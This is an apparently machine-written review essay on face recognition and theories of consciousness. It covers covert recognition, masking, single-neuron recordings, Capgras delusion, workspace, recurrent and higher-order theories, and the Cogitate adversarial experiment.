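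Burton, Young and colleagues, in *Understanding covert recognition* (1991), had already reproduced some of PH's results differently, by turning Bruce and Young's model into a working program and weakening the connections from the face recognition units to the person identity nodes. A known face then activates its node too weakly for the person to seem familiar, but enough to affect responses to related names. Young and Burton later compared the two programs in *Simulating face recognition* (1999). They concluded that Farah and colleagues' network could simulate only the data it was built to simulate, while their own usually succeeded on new tests. They were judging a rival to their own model, but testing on new data is reasonable, since a model with enough adjustable connections can be made to fit almost any one set of results.

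The models disagree about where the damage lies. Farah and colleagues held that prosopagnosia always starts with damage to early perception, which should make activity build up more slowly. Bobes and colleagues tested this in FE by recording a brain wave that typically follows a rare and meaningful stimulus. The wave differed between familiar and unfamiliar faces, and it began no later in FE than in healthy people. FE also did as well as healthy people at matching faces and judging their age and expression, so Bobes and colleagues think his early perception was relatively intact. Barton and colleagues caution, however, that nobody has shown that identifying a face uses the same information as judging its age or expression.

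Covert recognition may be a separate process rather than a weaker form of ordinary recognition. Bauer suggested that a separate route links vision to the parts of the brain involved in emotion and bypasses the usual route for recognising faces. This would explain why his patient's sweat responses indicated the right name more often than the patient's own choices did. Bobes and colleagues also suspect that areas that process emotional or social cues produced FE's covert recognition, partly because the brain wave was strongest over a different part of his scalp than usual.

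None of these models needs a higher-order representation to explain the covert effects, so the choice between them matters less to the question about illusion than it might seem. Farah and colleagues' network also names faces without such a representation before it is damaged. They count producing the right name as overt recognition, and a phone can do that without awareness. The network therefore shows that the patients' pattern of test scores can arise without a module for awareness. It doesn't show whether the patients have some faint awareness of who they are looking at.

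### Hiding a face from a healthy viewer

Studying healthy people avoids the complications of brain damage, but researchers have to keep the face out of the viewer's awareness. They can flash it very briefly and immediately replace it with another image, called a mask. They can also show the face to one eye and a stronger, changing image to the other, so the viewer sees only the changing one for a while.

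Detecting a face in these conditions is different from identifying the person. In the macaques that Shi and colleagues studied, cells signalled the presence of a face before they distinguished one face from another, so an interruption might prevent identification but not detection. In 2007 Yi Jiang, Patricia Costello and Sheng He found that upright faces hidden by a competing image in the other eye became visible sooner than upside-down ones. This suggests that the brain responds to a hidden face as a face, but doesn't show whether it recognises whose face it is.

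Information about a face's identity seems to survive this kind of suppression less well. After you stare at one face for a while, other faces look slightly different, in a way that depends on whose face it was. In 2005 Farshad Moradi and colleagues found that suppressing the face with a stronger image in the other eye effectively abolished this aftereffect, but left intact a simpler one that depends on the orientation of lines. They concluded that the competition between the eyes ends before the brain processes the information it uses to identify faces.

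In 2013, however, Maria Ida Gobbini and colleagues reported that people began to see their friends' faces through suppression sooner than strangers' faces. But viewers in such experiments press a button when something becomes visible, and they may glimpse the face before pressing it. The advantage for friends' faces could arise during that glimpse rather than while the face was fully hidden.

Masking experiments have given more support to unconscious identification. Ellis, Young and Koenken (1993), in *Covert Face Recognition without Prosopagnosia*, measured how long each person needed to see a face to recognise it, then showed faces for less time. Familiar faces still produced larger skin responses than unfamiliar ones. However, Stone and Valentine (2004), in *Better the devil you know?*, point out that the faces were visible for more than 50 milliseconds, so conscious recognition may not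 have been completely absent.

Stone and Valentine showed people a famous face and an unfamiliar one side by side for 17 milliseconds, covered both with jumbled parts of faces, and asked which side the famous person had been on. In the first experiment, participants chose the correct side 50.8 per cent of the time for famous people they later rated as good and 44.1 per cent of the time for those they rated as evil. In the second, the figures were 52.4 per cent for people they later said they liked and 43.2 per cent for people they disliked. For the same famous face, participants who disliked the person were correct less often than those who liked them, so the difference can't come from the photographs.

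The low scores are more informative than high ones would have been. Participants were told to pick the famous face, so anyone who saw it clearly would have picked it whether or not they liked the person. Choosing a disliked celebrity less than half the time suggests that the brain registered who it was and that the dislike led participants to choose the other face. But the experiments had only 27 and 20 participants, the effects were a few percentage points, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to confirm an effect in the predicted direction. Many participants had also seen outlines of faces or single features, so the faces weren't invisible, although everyone denied having recognised anyone.

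Masked priming tests how a face shown too briefly to notice affects the response to the next face. In 2009 Sid Kouider and colleagues reported that several face-responsive areas of the brain reacted less to a face just after an unnoticed image of the same person. The reduction occurred even when the two images differed, which suggests that these areas had registered something about the person's identity and were not just responding to a repeated picture. In a version with a longer gap, viewers consciously saw the earlier face, and repetition also affected areas in the frontal and parietal lobes.

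The studies make it likely that the brain processes some information about a face's identity despite visual masking, but the evidence from interocular suppression is more doubtful. The two methods interfere with vision in different ways, so the brain might well identify a face under one but not the other.

### When a neuron responds and its owner doesn't notice

Recordings like those that revealed the Aniston neuron offer a more direct test. In 2008 Quian Quiroga and colleagues took pictures that made such neurons fire and flashed them very briefly, each followed by a mask. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, the neurons fired when the patient recognised the picture but not when the patient didn't, even though the picture and its duration were the same.

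This looks like evidence that the Aniston neuron needs awareness to fire. According to the same review, the firing probably reflects awareness of a concept that the brain can store for later, such as having seen a picture of Aniston, and the medial temporal lobe, where these neurons lie, needn't contribute to the visual experience. As far as anyone knows, that region isn't needed for seeing, and other parts of the brain could register her face without these neurons firing. *Timing of Single-Neuron and Local Field Potential Responses*, which analyses the same experiment, notes that some researchers connect the all-or-none responses with conscious access, while others think they may merely be a consequence of the experience.

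The attentional blink, another way of making people miss a picture, gave a different result. When two targets appear in quick succession in a stream of pictures, people who notice the first often miss the second. Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017) used this effect in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They recorded 2,735 neurons in 21 patients and compared the neurons' responses to the same pictures when patients noticed them and when they didn't. Neurons still fired to their preferred pictures when the patients missed them, but more weakly, later and with less regular timing. The difference was larger towards the front of the medial temporal lobe.

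In Neuroscience News' *Your Neurons Register Familiar Faces, Whether You Notice Them or Not*, Florian Mormann, one of the researchers, says that a person's "Roger Federer cell" can become active even when they don't notice Federer in a stream of images. He concludes that neurons carry highly abstract information that is inaccessible to conscious experience. This goes further than the skin responses because such a cell represents a particular person rather than just someone familiar.

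The conflict with the earlier result may come from how the researchers hid the pictures. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings inside the human brain, suggests that drawing attention away from a picture leaves more of the processing intact than other methods do. This fits with a 2025 preprint, *Single-neuron activity reflects visual awareness in human lateral occipital complex*, which reports recordings from a region important for recognising shapes and objects. The researchers could reliably identify the picture from the neurons' activity only when the person consciously perceived it, both with masking and with two methods that set one eye against the other. They didn't use the attentional blink. In a current project on masking, described in FernUni's *Perceptual thresholds of object recognition with backward masking*, Reber and Mormann are investigating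 whether responses are all-or-none or graded.

When each eye sees a different picture, people's perception switches back and forth between the two. According to *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception*, neurons in the medial temporal lobe start to favour the coming picture about a second before perception changes. If so, the brain begins to represent one picture while the person is still aware of the other.

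### Capgras delusion and the feeling of familiarity

People with Capgras delusion believe that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their husband or wife. In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that this is roughly the reverse of covert recognition, because the face's identity is available but the usual emotional response is missing. Ellis and colleagues tested the idea in 1997 and found that five patients with the delusion showed no stronger skin conductance responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones.

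In the same year, William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran described DS, a man who took his parents for impostors when he saw them but not when he spoke to them on the telephone. This suggests that he still knew who his parents were, and that the fault lay between seeing their faces and responding to them. Bobes and colleagues note that a model by Breen, Caine and Coltheart explains both disorders by adding one separate path to Bruce and Young's scheme, from the face recognition units to an emotional system. In covert recognition this path still works but the path to the person's identity doesn't, and in Capgras delusion the damage is the other way round.

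A missing response can't fully explain the delusion, however. In 1995 Daniel Tranel, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio described patients with frontal lobe damage who recognised familiar faces but showed no special skin response to them. These patients didn't accuse anyone of being an impostor. Many researchers therefore think that Capgras patients have a second problem, which stops them from rejecting a very implausible idea.

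It is also unclear whether patients feel that anything is missing. A patient might notice that his wife seems strangely unfamiliar and then try to explain it. But Max Coltheart, Peter Menzies and John Sutton argued in 2010 that the failure of the response is unconscious, and that the first thing the patient becomes aware of is the belief that this woman isn't his wife. On their account, the patient makes no judgement about his own state in between. In either case the delusion is first-order, because it is a false belief about who the woman is.

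Familiarity can also occur without identification, as when a man at the bus stop looks familiar but we can't place him. Textbooks describe familiarity as a matter of degree. LibreTexts' *Familiarity and Recognition Memory* gives one hypothesis about how it arises. When the brain processes something, the neurons that respond most strongly to it strengthen their connections, so they suppress competing neurons more effectively the next time. The resulting pattern of activity is sharper, and people can use its sharpness to judge how familiar the thing is.

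If that is right, the feeling of familiarity depends on a property of the viewer's own brain activity. It could still represent the face rather than that activity, because a signal can depend on one thing and represent another, as the petrol gauge does. To work out which it represents, it helps to ask when the feeling would be mistaken. Suppose a stranger's face on a poster seems familiar only because the photograph is unusually clear and easy to take in. The feeling is false if it represents the face as one the viewer has met before, but true if it represents the viewer's processing as going smoothly. In the second case, the viewer's only mistake is to conclude that they know the person.

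In a 1989 experiment on how people use such signals, Larry Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse flashed a word just before showing the same word in a memory test. People who didn't notice the flash more often claimed to remember words they hadn't studied. When people could see the flash, the effect reversed, apparently because they attributed the ease of reading to it. People evidently can treat ease as a fact about their own processing and correct for it, but it doesn't follow that the feeling was about their processing before they thought about its cause.

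How people use the feeling may be a better guide to whether it is first-order or higher-order. Someone who waves at a familiar face across the street uses the feeling as information about the other person. Someone who keeps trying to remember a name because it seems to be on the tip of their tongue uses a similar feeling as information about their own memory. So the feeling is plausibly first-order in the first use and higher-order in the second. The philosopher Jérôme Dokic argues that such feelings are primarily bodily experiences that we learn to connect with what we know. That would also make them first-order, as the term is used here.

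None of these views implies that the feeling of familiarity is an illusion of phenomenality. A brain could correctly represent its own processing as smooth without representing the smoothness as a private, indescribable quality. An illusionist may well think that the warm glow people describe when they recognise someone does involve the illusion. But PH and Bauer's patient responded to people's identities while reporting no recognition at all, so if they lacked the glow, it didn't produce their responses.

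### Cautious answers and weak awareness

The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that the standard evidence shows any perception without consciousness. In *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered* (2018), he argues that people who can tell stimuli apart but deny seeing them may be weakly conscious of them and cautious about saying so. He calls this the problem of the criterion. If people can't tell the stimuli apart even when they try, something in their brains may still respond, but he doubts that the people themselves perceive anything. This is the problem of attribution.

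Signal detection theory makes the worry about caution precise. The brain's response to a stimulus varies from trial to trial, and there is some response even when nothing is there. Let d′ be the distance between the average responses with and without the stimulus, in standard deviations. A person says "yes" when the response exceeds a criterion k, measured from the average without the stimulus. If the responses have normal distributions with the same spread, then:

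P(yes when present) = 1 − Φ(k − d′)

P(right in a choice between two) = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If d′ = 1 and the criterion is a cautious k = 2, the person says "yes" on only 16 per cent of the trials with a stimulus. But if the stimulus appears in one of two intervals and the person has to say which, they can choose the interval that produced the stronger internal response and be right 76 per cent of the time. An experimenter could easily mistake this difference for unconscious perception, although both answers depend on the same signal.

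Phillips's main example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex deny seeing things but can guess quite well about them. Careful tests of one patient, GY, fit a model in which his visual signal is weak and he is cautious about reporting it. The attentional blink seems open to the same objection, because the researchers relied on patients to say whether they had noticed a picture. A patient who glimpsed Federer might well say no, and might also have forgotten the glimpse before being asked. The weaker and later neural responses to missed pictures would fit either weak awareness or none.

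Caution explains much less about Bauer's patient. He had to choose one of five names, so he could not cautiously answer "no", and he still did no better than chance. Stone and Valentine also made people choose, and caution gives no reason to pick the unfamiliar face when the other belongs to someone they dislike. But the participants might have been faintly aware of something unpleasant on one side and avoided it. They would then have had some awareness of what the face meant to them, but not of who it was.

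For these cases Phillips would have to rely on the problem of attribution. Sweating more at the right name plausibly isn't something the patient does, any more than digestion is. FE is a harder case because he himself chose which face was more trustworthy. But FE also did better when he went by a vague sense of familiarity, which sounds like weak awareness. Both halves of Phillips's objection have some force against his case, though it isn't obvious that FE was aware of anything familiar when he was only thinking about trust.

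Phillips has critics on both points. The philosopher Ned Block holds that a representation in a subsystem of the brain isn't perceptual unless it belongs to the individual, so on his view, showing that a hidden face gets a perceptual representation also shows that the person perceives it. Phillips replies, in effect, that the experiments fail to establish that the representation belongs to the individual. On caution, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau argued in a 2021 comment on Phillips's later work on blindsight that a change of criterion may sometimes affect what people perceive as well as what they are willing to say. Signal detection theory can't settle this on its own, and Phillips himself quotes a psychologist who says the theory leaves open whether signals below the criterion are conscious.

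Phillips also compares the word "perception" to the word "gold". A single atom of the element gold isn't golden, and one might say that the element only constitutes gold, in the everyday sense, when enough of it comes together. Similarly, the process that psychologists call perception might only constitute perception when it is conscious. One could say the same about recognition and deny that PH recognised anyone. But the original comment about Jennifer Aniston was about a brain region that identifies a face and sends a summary to other regions. That description could be true of PH's brain whether or not we say that PH himself recognised the face.

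### What this means for the illusion

If the dissociations are real, and some patients and viewers register who a person is without being aware of it, then identifying a face doesn't require a judgement about one's own recognition, let alone a judgement that the recognition has a private, felt quality. Identifying a face would also fail the test that Mason and Lavery apply to supposed signs of sentience in fish, although something that depends on it, such as telling a friend who you just saw, might pass.

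Even then, the evidence would be about particular acts of recognition, not whole minds. Bauer's patient was awake and could see the faces. If illusionists are right about people in general, he presumably had the illusion of phenomenality about the colour of a person's hair or the sound of the names, and only his recognition of the person happened without it. The participants in the masking experiments saw the masks, so they presumably had the illusion too. These cases therefore can't show that a creature without any illusion could recognise faces. The phone is better evidence for that, if what it does counts as recognition.

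If Phillips is right, however, and people are always at least faintly aware of the faces they recognise, then the human evidence includes no example of recognition without awareness, and the argument depends more on machines and animals. But even if awareness always accompanies recognition in humans, it doesn't follow that recognition requires awareness, as the example of mental arithmetic showed. A faint awareness of who someone is also needn't include a false belief about that awareness. FE could have had a dim sense that he knew a face without making any judgement about what kind of thing that sense was.

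## Feedback and broadcasting within the brain

Several theories of consciousness would allow FE's dim sense of knowing a face to be conscious even if he made no judgement about himself. On these theories, whether the sense is conscious depends on how his brain handles information about the face. A brain could handle that information in the required way without representing any of its own states, so it would need no illusion about them. The best known of these theories are recurrent processing theory, which comes from the Dutch neuroscientist Victor Lamme, and global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and Stanislas Dehaene and others turned into an account of the brain.

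### Lamme on recognising a face

When someone looks at a face, activity first sweeps forward through the visual areas, each of which passes its results on to the next. According to *A new low*, Kozuch's defence of Lamme's approach, this sweep reaches the highest visual areas after about 100 milliseconds and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, after about 150. Soon after the sweep reaches an area, higher areas begin to send signals back to it, and neurons within the area start to influence each other. This is called recurrent processing, and it allows a cell that responds to a patch of texture to respond differently depending on whether the patch belongs to an object or to the background.

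*Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from supporters of five theories. In his statement, Lamme says that the forward sweep is unconscious no matter how far it reaches, and that recurrent processing within the visual cortex is enough for a conscious sensation. Recurrent processing that extends to the frontal lobes lets the person remember and report the stimulus, but he thinks the experience doesn't depend on that, or on any representation of the experience.

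Much of the evidence comes from interrupting the feedback. Kozuch describes an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to V5, an area that specialises in motion, made people see a small moving streak of light. When a second pulse about 25 milliseconds later suppressed V1, where most visual information enters the cortex, they didn't see the streak. Lamme thinks the second pulse cut off the signal returning from V5. In a 2012 study by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues, signs of recurrent processing between higher and earlier visual areas predicted whether people saw a masked face. Some critics say that masks, and some of the magnetic pulses, may work by disturbing the forward signal.

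Lamme has also discussed how the responses of face cells in monkeys change over time. The cells' first impulses distinguish faces from other objects but are much the same for all faces. About 50 milliseconds later, the cells begin to distinguish viewpoints and expressions. Signals that identify an individual from any viewpoint appear with a delay of about 200 milliseconds, when recurrent processing is well under way. Lamme concludes that face recognition "as we know it" is tightly linked to conscious vision. By this he means seeing the face and knowing what it looks like, whose it is and what emotion it shows.

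The timings alone don't support such a strong conclusion. The brain may take longer to identify a face than to detect one simply because identification is harder, just as a calculator takes longer over a long sum. The recordings compared different moments in the response to faces that the monkeys could see plainly. To link the late signals to consciousness, researchers would have to show that these signals disappear when the monkey fails to see the face.

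The 200 milliseconds is also not a fixed minimum. In the experiments by She and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, face cells began to signal familiarity or finer differences between faces after only about 100 milliseconds. This doesn't refute Lamme, since recurrent processing can start that early within a single area, but it makes it harder to argue that recognition begins with the later signal.

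Covert recognition is a more direct problem for Lamme. He accepts that unconscious vision can do a lot, so he could answer that PH and the participants in masking experiments didn't recognise faces "as we know it". But if that phrase includes consciously seeing the face and knowing whose it is, the claim that such recognition needs consciousness is almost true by definition, and it doesn't settle what the face region can do on its own.

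In 2025, Lamme also placed recognition later than his discussion of face cells suggests. He now lists it with working memory among the things that become possible when recurrent processing spreads across the whole brain, after local feedback has already produced a conscious sensation. A viewer could then consciously see a woman's face before recognising her as Aniston. Kozuch restricts his version of the theory to simpler properties, such as brightness, colour, shape and motion, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether recognising an object ever has a felt quality of its own. If it doesn't, knowing who Aniston is adds nothing to the viewer's experience of how her face looks.

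### A message that many systems can use

The second commenter's idea that a face region sends out a summary is close to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised systems working in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, give face perception as an example of a process that can run automatically and without awareness. On this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, a network of neurons with long-range connections that is densest in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal cortex. The workspace amplifies the information and broadcasts it to the specialised systems, so the viewer can say Aniston's name, remember having seen her, or call a friend in to watch.

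Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is just this global availability, whatever the information is about. In the statements that Mudrik and colleagues collected, Dehaene says that seeing a face, making an error and being sad are all conscious only if the information is in the workspace. "This is Jennifer Aniston" would therefore be conscious when broadcast and unconscious when it stayed in the face region, and the same would hold for a message about the viewer's own attention. This answers the second commenter's puzzle about models of attention and models of faces, since on workspace theory neither matters just because it is a simplified model.

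Their other example, adrenaline, shows that wide distribution isn't enough. Adrenaline reaches much of the body, but nobody can use it to say what the threat is or to work out how to avoid it. The workspace has to make a particular piece of information available for flexible use, including uses the person has never tried.

Dehaene lists several reasons why information may fail to reach the workspace, and they can all apply to Aniston's face. While a viewer is thinking about something else, their knowledge of her face lies dormant in the connections between neurons. If a mask follows her picture too quickly, the activity the picture causes may be too weak or brief to enter the workspace. If the viewer is attending to another picture, as in the attentional blink, the workspace is already occupied. Damage could also disconnect the cells that respond to her face from the workspace, which is one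 of the disputed explanations of covert recognition.

The theory also predicts that, as a stimulus becomes stronger, workspace activity should stay low and then suddenly jump to a sustained, widespread state, roughly 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. This jump is called ignition. In 2018 Pieter Roelfsema's team showed monkeys a barely visible dot. Visual areas responded strongly even when the monkeys reported no dot, whereas prefrontal neurons ignited when the monkeys reported one, even on trials without a dot. Dehaene counts this as early support. A defender of Lamme could reply that the prefrontal activity accompanied deciding and reporting, and that the visual areas were responding to a dot the monkeys had experienced too faintly to report.

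Workspace theory includes some account of self-representation. Dehaene and Naccache say that a conscious machine should have two properties, global availability and self-monitoring, which is the machine's ability to gather information about itself and use it in reasoning. They think that to send information where it will be useful, a system needs some model of its own abilities. In other work, Dehaene and his colleagues treat the two properties as separate dimensions of consciousness, which leaves it unclear what to say about a system that has only global availability. But self-monitoring needn't involve an illusion. A viewer who notices that they can't remember Aniston's name is representing their own memory, and may be representing it accurately.

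Dehaene and Naccache discuss a language model, Claude, whose case suggests that one of the two properties can exist without the other. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked inside the model for representations that it could report. When it had read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French", it answered that the passage was in French but went on writing in Spanish. The model seems to have used the replaced representation to answer questions and reason, while a separate, routine process kept track of the language. Before the training that turned it into an assistant, the model had this workspace-like structure but showed no clear sign of self-monitoring. Dehaene and Naccache still urge caution about comparing it with a human mind, partly because it has no body and no lasting memory of events.

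### The Cogitate experiment

Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. A purely feedforward recogniser passes a picture from layer to layer and never sends anything back, so no layer's activity can come back to affect it. The recogniser's phi is therefore zero, and according to IIT it isn't conscious, however well it recognises faces.

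Supporters of IIT and workspace theory had mostly tested their theories separately, often with methods that favoured their own side. The Cogitate consortium got both groups to agree in advance on predictions and what would count as failure, and left the data collection and analysis to neutral teams. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people. Of these, 120 were scanned with fMRI, 102 with MEG, which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains.

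The participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and watched for particular targets. Each category had 20 members, shown from the front and from both sides. The researchers wanted to know which parts of the brain carried information about what people were seeing, and for how long. Everything was easy to see, so the study didn't compare seen with unseen faces.

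IIT predicted that the information would be strongest towards the back of the brain and would last as long as the picture did, with sustained synchrony between early visual areas and areas that specialise in faces or objects. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the information too, with one burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. It also predicted brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the specialised areas.

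Both theories had successes and failures. A computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70 per cent using prefrontal electrodes, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could also tell which way a face was pointing, but only using the electrodes at the back. The second burst that workspace theory predicted didn't appear at any of 655 prefrontal electrodes, even though the same region responded strongly when pictures appeared. Some electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, as IIT predicted, but the sustained synchrony was missing. The consortium concluded that the results substantially challenged both theories.

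One negative result bears directly on the message about Jennifer Aniston. The prefrontal electrodes picked up no detectable information about which of the 20 faces, objects or letters someone was looking at. If the workspace broadcasts everything a viewer is conscious of, and the prefrontal cortex is central to it, that information should have been there. The result is weaker evidence for faces, because the electrodes at the back of the brain picked up sustained information about the identity of objects and letters but not of faces, so the method may have been poor at detecting facial identity. The faces were also computer-generated strangers, so viewers had no name or biography to broadcast. The absence of information about objects and letters is harder for workspace theory to explain.

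The experiment tested the two theories' claims about where and when consciousness arises in the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could change those claims and keep the central idea. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an assessment of how researchers test theories of consciousness, notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out further tests in monkeys and mice.

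### What prefrontal activity can show

Ned Block thinks both sides have put too much weight on decoding, the use of brain activity to work out what someone is seeing. In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*, which discusses an early version of the Cogitate results, he argues that failing to decode a face from activity in the prefrontal cortex (PFC) doesn't refute workspace theory, and that succeeding doesn't confirm it.

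Workspace theory could be true even if nobody could work out from prefrontal activity whose face a person was seeing or which way it was pointing. The prefrontal cortex might contain only a pointer to the visual representation, much as a library catalogue card gives a book's location but not its contents. Prefrontal activity would then direct other systems to the face region without repeating what the face region represents.

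Prefrontal activity that matches what someone sees may be misleading, because people also think about what they see. Block calls this the bored monkey problem. A monkey with nothing to do except watch moving stripes may notice which way they are going, and its prefrontal activity may reflect noticing rather than seeing. In the Cogitate experiment, a participant might have thought "another face" without caring which way it was turned. Block suggests that this could explain why the prefrontal cortex carried information about faces but not about their orientation.

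Block supports the point with an experiment by Claire Sergent and colleagues, who played people vowels hidden in noise. At the threshold of hearing, a vowel produced either widespread brain activity or very little, with few cases in between, even when the listeners had another task. When the experimenters asked what was on their minds, listeners were more likely to say "the sound" if the widespread activity had just occurred. Workspace theorists could take the widespread activity as a sign of awareness, even when listeners don't have to report the sound. But "the sound" made up only 19 per cent of the answers. At some volumes, listeners mostly named something else, although they could identify about 95 per cent of the same vowels when that was their task. Block thinks they may well have heard the vowels without thinking about them, in which case the widespread activity may be a sign of thought.

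Block's argument doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex is irrelevant, but he points out that the pointer view also has problems. When surgeons stimulate the prefrontal cortex electrically, patients generally go on seeing the doctor's face as before. If their experience depended on a prefrontal pointer, one might expect the current to disturb it. Block treats this evidence with caution too, because the current may be too crude to disturb the experience, or may affect the patient's ability to report the change.

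Block is also involved in a test of recurrent processing theory against two higher-order theories, on which seeing a face is conscious only if the brain also represents or monitors its own seeing. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025) describes one experiment to test whether people experience the edges of their visual field as more vivid than activity in the visual cortex would predict. Another uses changes in pictures that people often miss, to test whether prefrontal activity follows what they experience after controlling for later thought. By February 2025, the first behavioural results weakly favoured the higher-order theories. The project's director, Biyu He, called these results inconclusive and expected the best evidence to come from brain scans still under way.

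### A conscious pair of neurons?

Theories that don't require self-representation seem to make consciousness easy to build. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue that for each theory they consider, a tiny network could meet the theory's conditions, though hardly anyone would call that network conscious. For instance, if recurrent processing is enough for consciousness, two neurons that send signals to each other are conscious.

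Such a pair could even help to recognise a face. In the earlier matching example, a photograph scored 0.96 against Jennifer Aniston and 0.80 against Halle Berry. Suppose that two units start with these scores, and that in each round each unit loses half of the other's activity but can't fall below zero:

Round 1: Aniston 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56, Berry 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32

Round 2: Aniston 0.56 − 0.16 = 0.40, Berry 0.32 − 0.28 = 0.04

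Round 3: Aniston 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, Berry 0

Only Aniston's unit is still active, so the program prints her name. The two units form a recurrent network, but the program could have picked the larger number directly, so it would be strange to say that adding this feedback gave it a conscious experience.

An engineer could do the same sums without feedback, and get the same output, by building a new pair of units for each round and connecting each pair only to the next. *Consciousness*, an article on whether consciousness is a matter of neurons or of electromagnetic fields, summarises a more general argument by Adrien Doerig and colleagues that one can unfold a recurrent network into a feedforward one with the same inputs and outputs. If they are right, a theory that requires feedback could count one face recogniser as conscious and another as unconscious even though both gave the same answer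 to every photograph.

Making the network bigger doesn't solve the problem by itself. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason why this should be more conscious than three. They also describe a nine-neuron network that meets a measure of complexity Giulio Tononi proposed with Gerald Edelman before developing IIT. They don't deny that feedback and complexity matter, but they think something else must also be needed.

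Some theorists accept that even very simple systems can be conscious. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* reports that IIT allows even a single photodiode or a thermostat to be conscious, and that Tononi tells critics our intuitions about such cases are often wrong. Herzog and colleagues attribute a similar view to Lamme, that small networks have a tiny amount of consciousness. They ask what happens when two such networks join up. It isn't obvious why the networks should form one consciousness rather than remain two, or why a brain full of feedback loops should have a single experience of a face.

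Others say that the argument misreads the theories. *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020), a blog post on Doerig and colleagues' later version of the argument, says that workspace and higher-order theories are meant to supplement existing neuroscience. On this reading, the theories explain why brain-like systems are conscious, and don't claim that any dozen neurons with the right wiring would be. This is a fair reply for workspace theory, because a workspace makes little sense without systems for memory, planning and speech that can use what it broadcasts. It also fits Kozuch's version of Lamme's theory, which is about feedback in the visual cortex and assumes suitable background activity elsewhere in the brain. In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau reply similarly that the monitoring mechanism in their own theory has to feed into a general system for forming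 beliefs and making decisions.

Doerig and colleagues object that such additions are arbitrary unless the theory predicts them. For workspace theory this seems too harsh, since systems that can share information are part of the original idea. But a theory that explains only why brain-like systems are conscious does not make clear whether a phone that recognises its owner is conscious. How far it applies to a wasp depends on how similar a wasp's brain must be to a human brain.

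## Confidence and higher-order representation

On Lamme's and Dehaene's theories, a viewer can consciously see a face without representing any of their own mental states. Higher-order theories deny this. If the brain represents only "this is Jennifer Aniston", the viewer has recognised her unconsciously. The viewer sees her consciously only if the brain also represents something like "I am seeing Jennifer Aniston". Higher-order theories therefore separate judgements about a face from judgements about oneself, which is roughly the distinction that the guess about faces depends on. But the guess was about an illusion, and representing "I am seeing Jennifer Aniston" usually isn't one, because it is usually true.

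### Being aware of seeing a face

Most higher-order theories start from what the philosopher David Rosenthal calls the transitivity principle. Brown, Lau and LeDoux, in *The Misunderstood Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, state that if you are in no way aware of being in a mental state, there is nothing it is like for you to be in it. Suppose a driver slows down at a road sign while absorbed in a conversation. By this principle, if she is in no way aware of seeing the sign, she doesn't consciously see it, even though her brain registered it well enough to move her foot.

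The philosopher Fred Dretske disputed this principle, though it seems obvious. He held that a conscious state makes us aware of something, such as the sign, and that we needn't also be aware of the state. Lamme would agree. Anyone who accepts the principle must explain how we become aware of our own seeing. Higher-order theorists answer that the brain represents the seeing, but they disagree about what this representation is like.

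Rosenthal thinks the higher-order state is a thought. In *Empirical Support for Higher-order Theories of Conscious Awareness*, Lau and Rosenthal (2011) say that this state represents oneself as being in the first-order state, so on this version it has to refer to a self. The thought is usually unconscious, because being aware of it would take a further thought about it. Someone watching *Friends* therefore doesn't notice a stream of thoughts about what she is seeing, and the theory doesn't require an endless series of higher-order thoughts.

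Critics object that babies and dogs probably don't have thoughts about themselves. Brown and colleagues reply that the theory needs only a very thin notion of self. They borrow the psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between being aware of a fact, such as that an apple is present, and knowing that I am now seeing an apple, and say that simple conscious perception doesn't need the second, more reflective kind of awareness. They leave open whether animals, infants or machines have the thin notion of self, and say that nobody can yet test this.

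Richard Brown has also developed a version of the higher-order theory. Rosenthal holds that the higher-order thought makes the first-order state conscious, whereas Brown holds that phenomenal consciousness simply consists in having the right sort of higher-order representation. On his view, what it is like to see Aniston depends on that representation and not on the visual state it describes. The representation can have the same content as in Rosenthal's version, including the reference to oneself. The two versions differ over cases in which the visual state is missing.

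### A monitor that needn't mention a self

Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory replaces the thought with a more specific mechanism. In *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, Michel starts from the fact that neurons often fire when the thing they represent isn't there. The cells that represent Barack Obama's face may fire spontaneously, and remembering or expecting something can also activate visual areas. If the brain treated all these signals as perceptions of the outside world, people would keep seeing Obama when he wasn't there.

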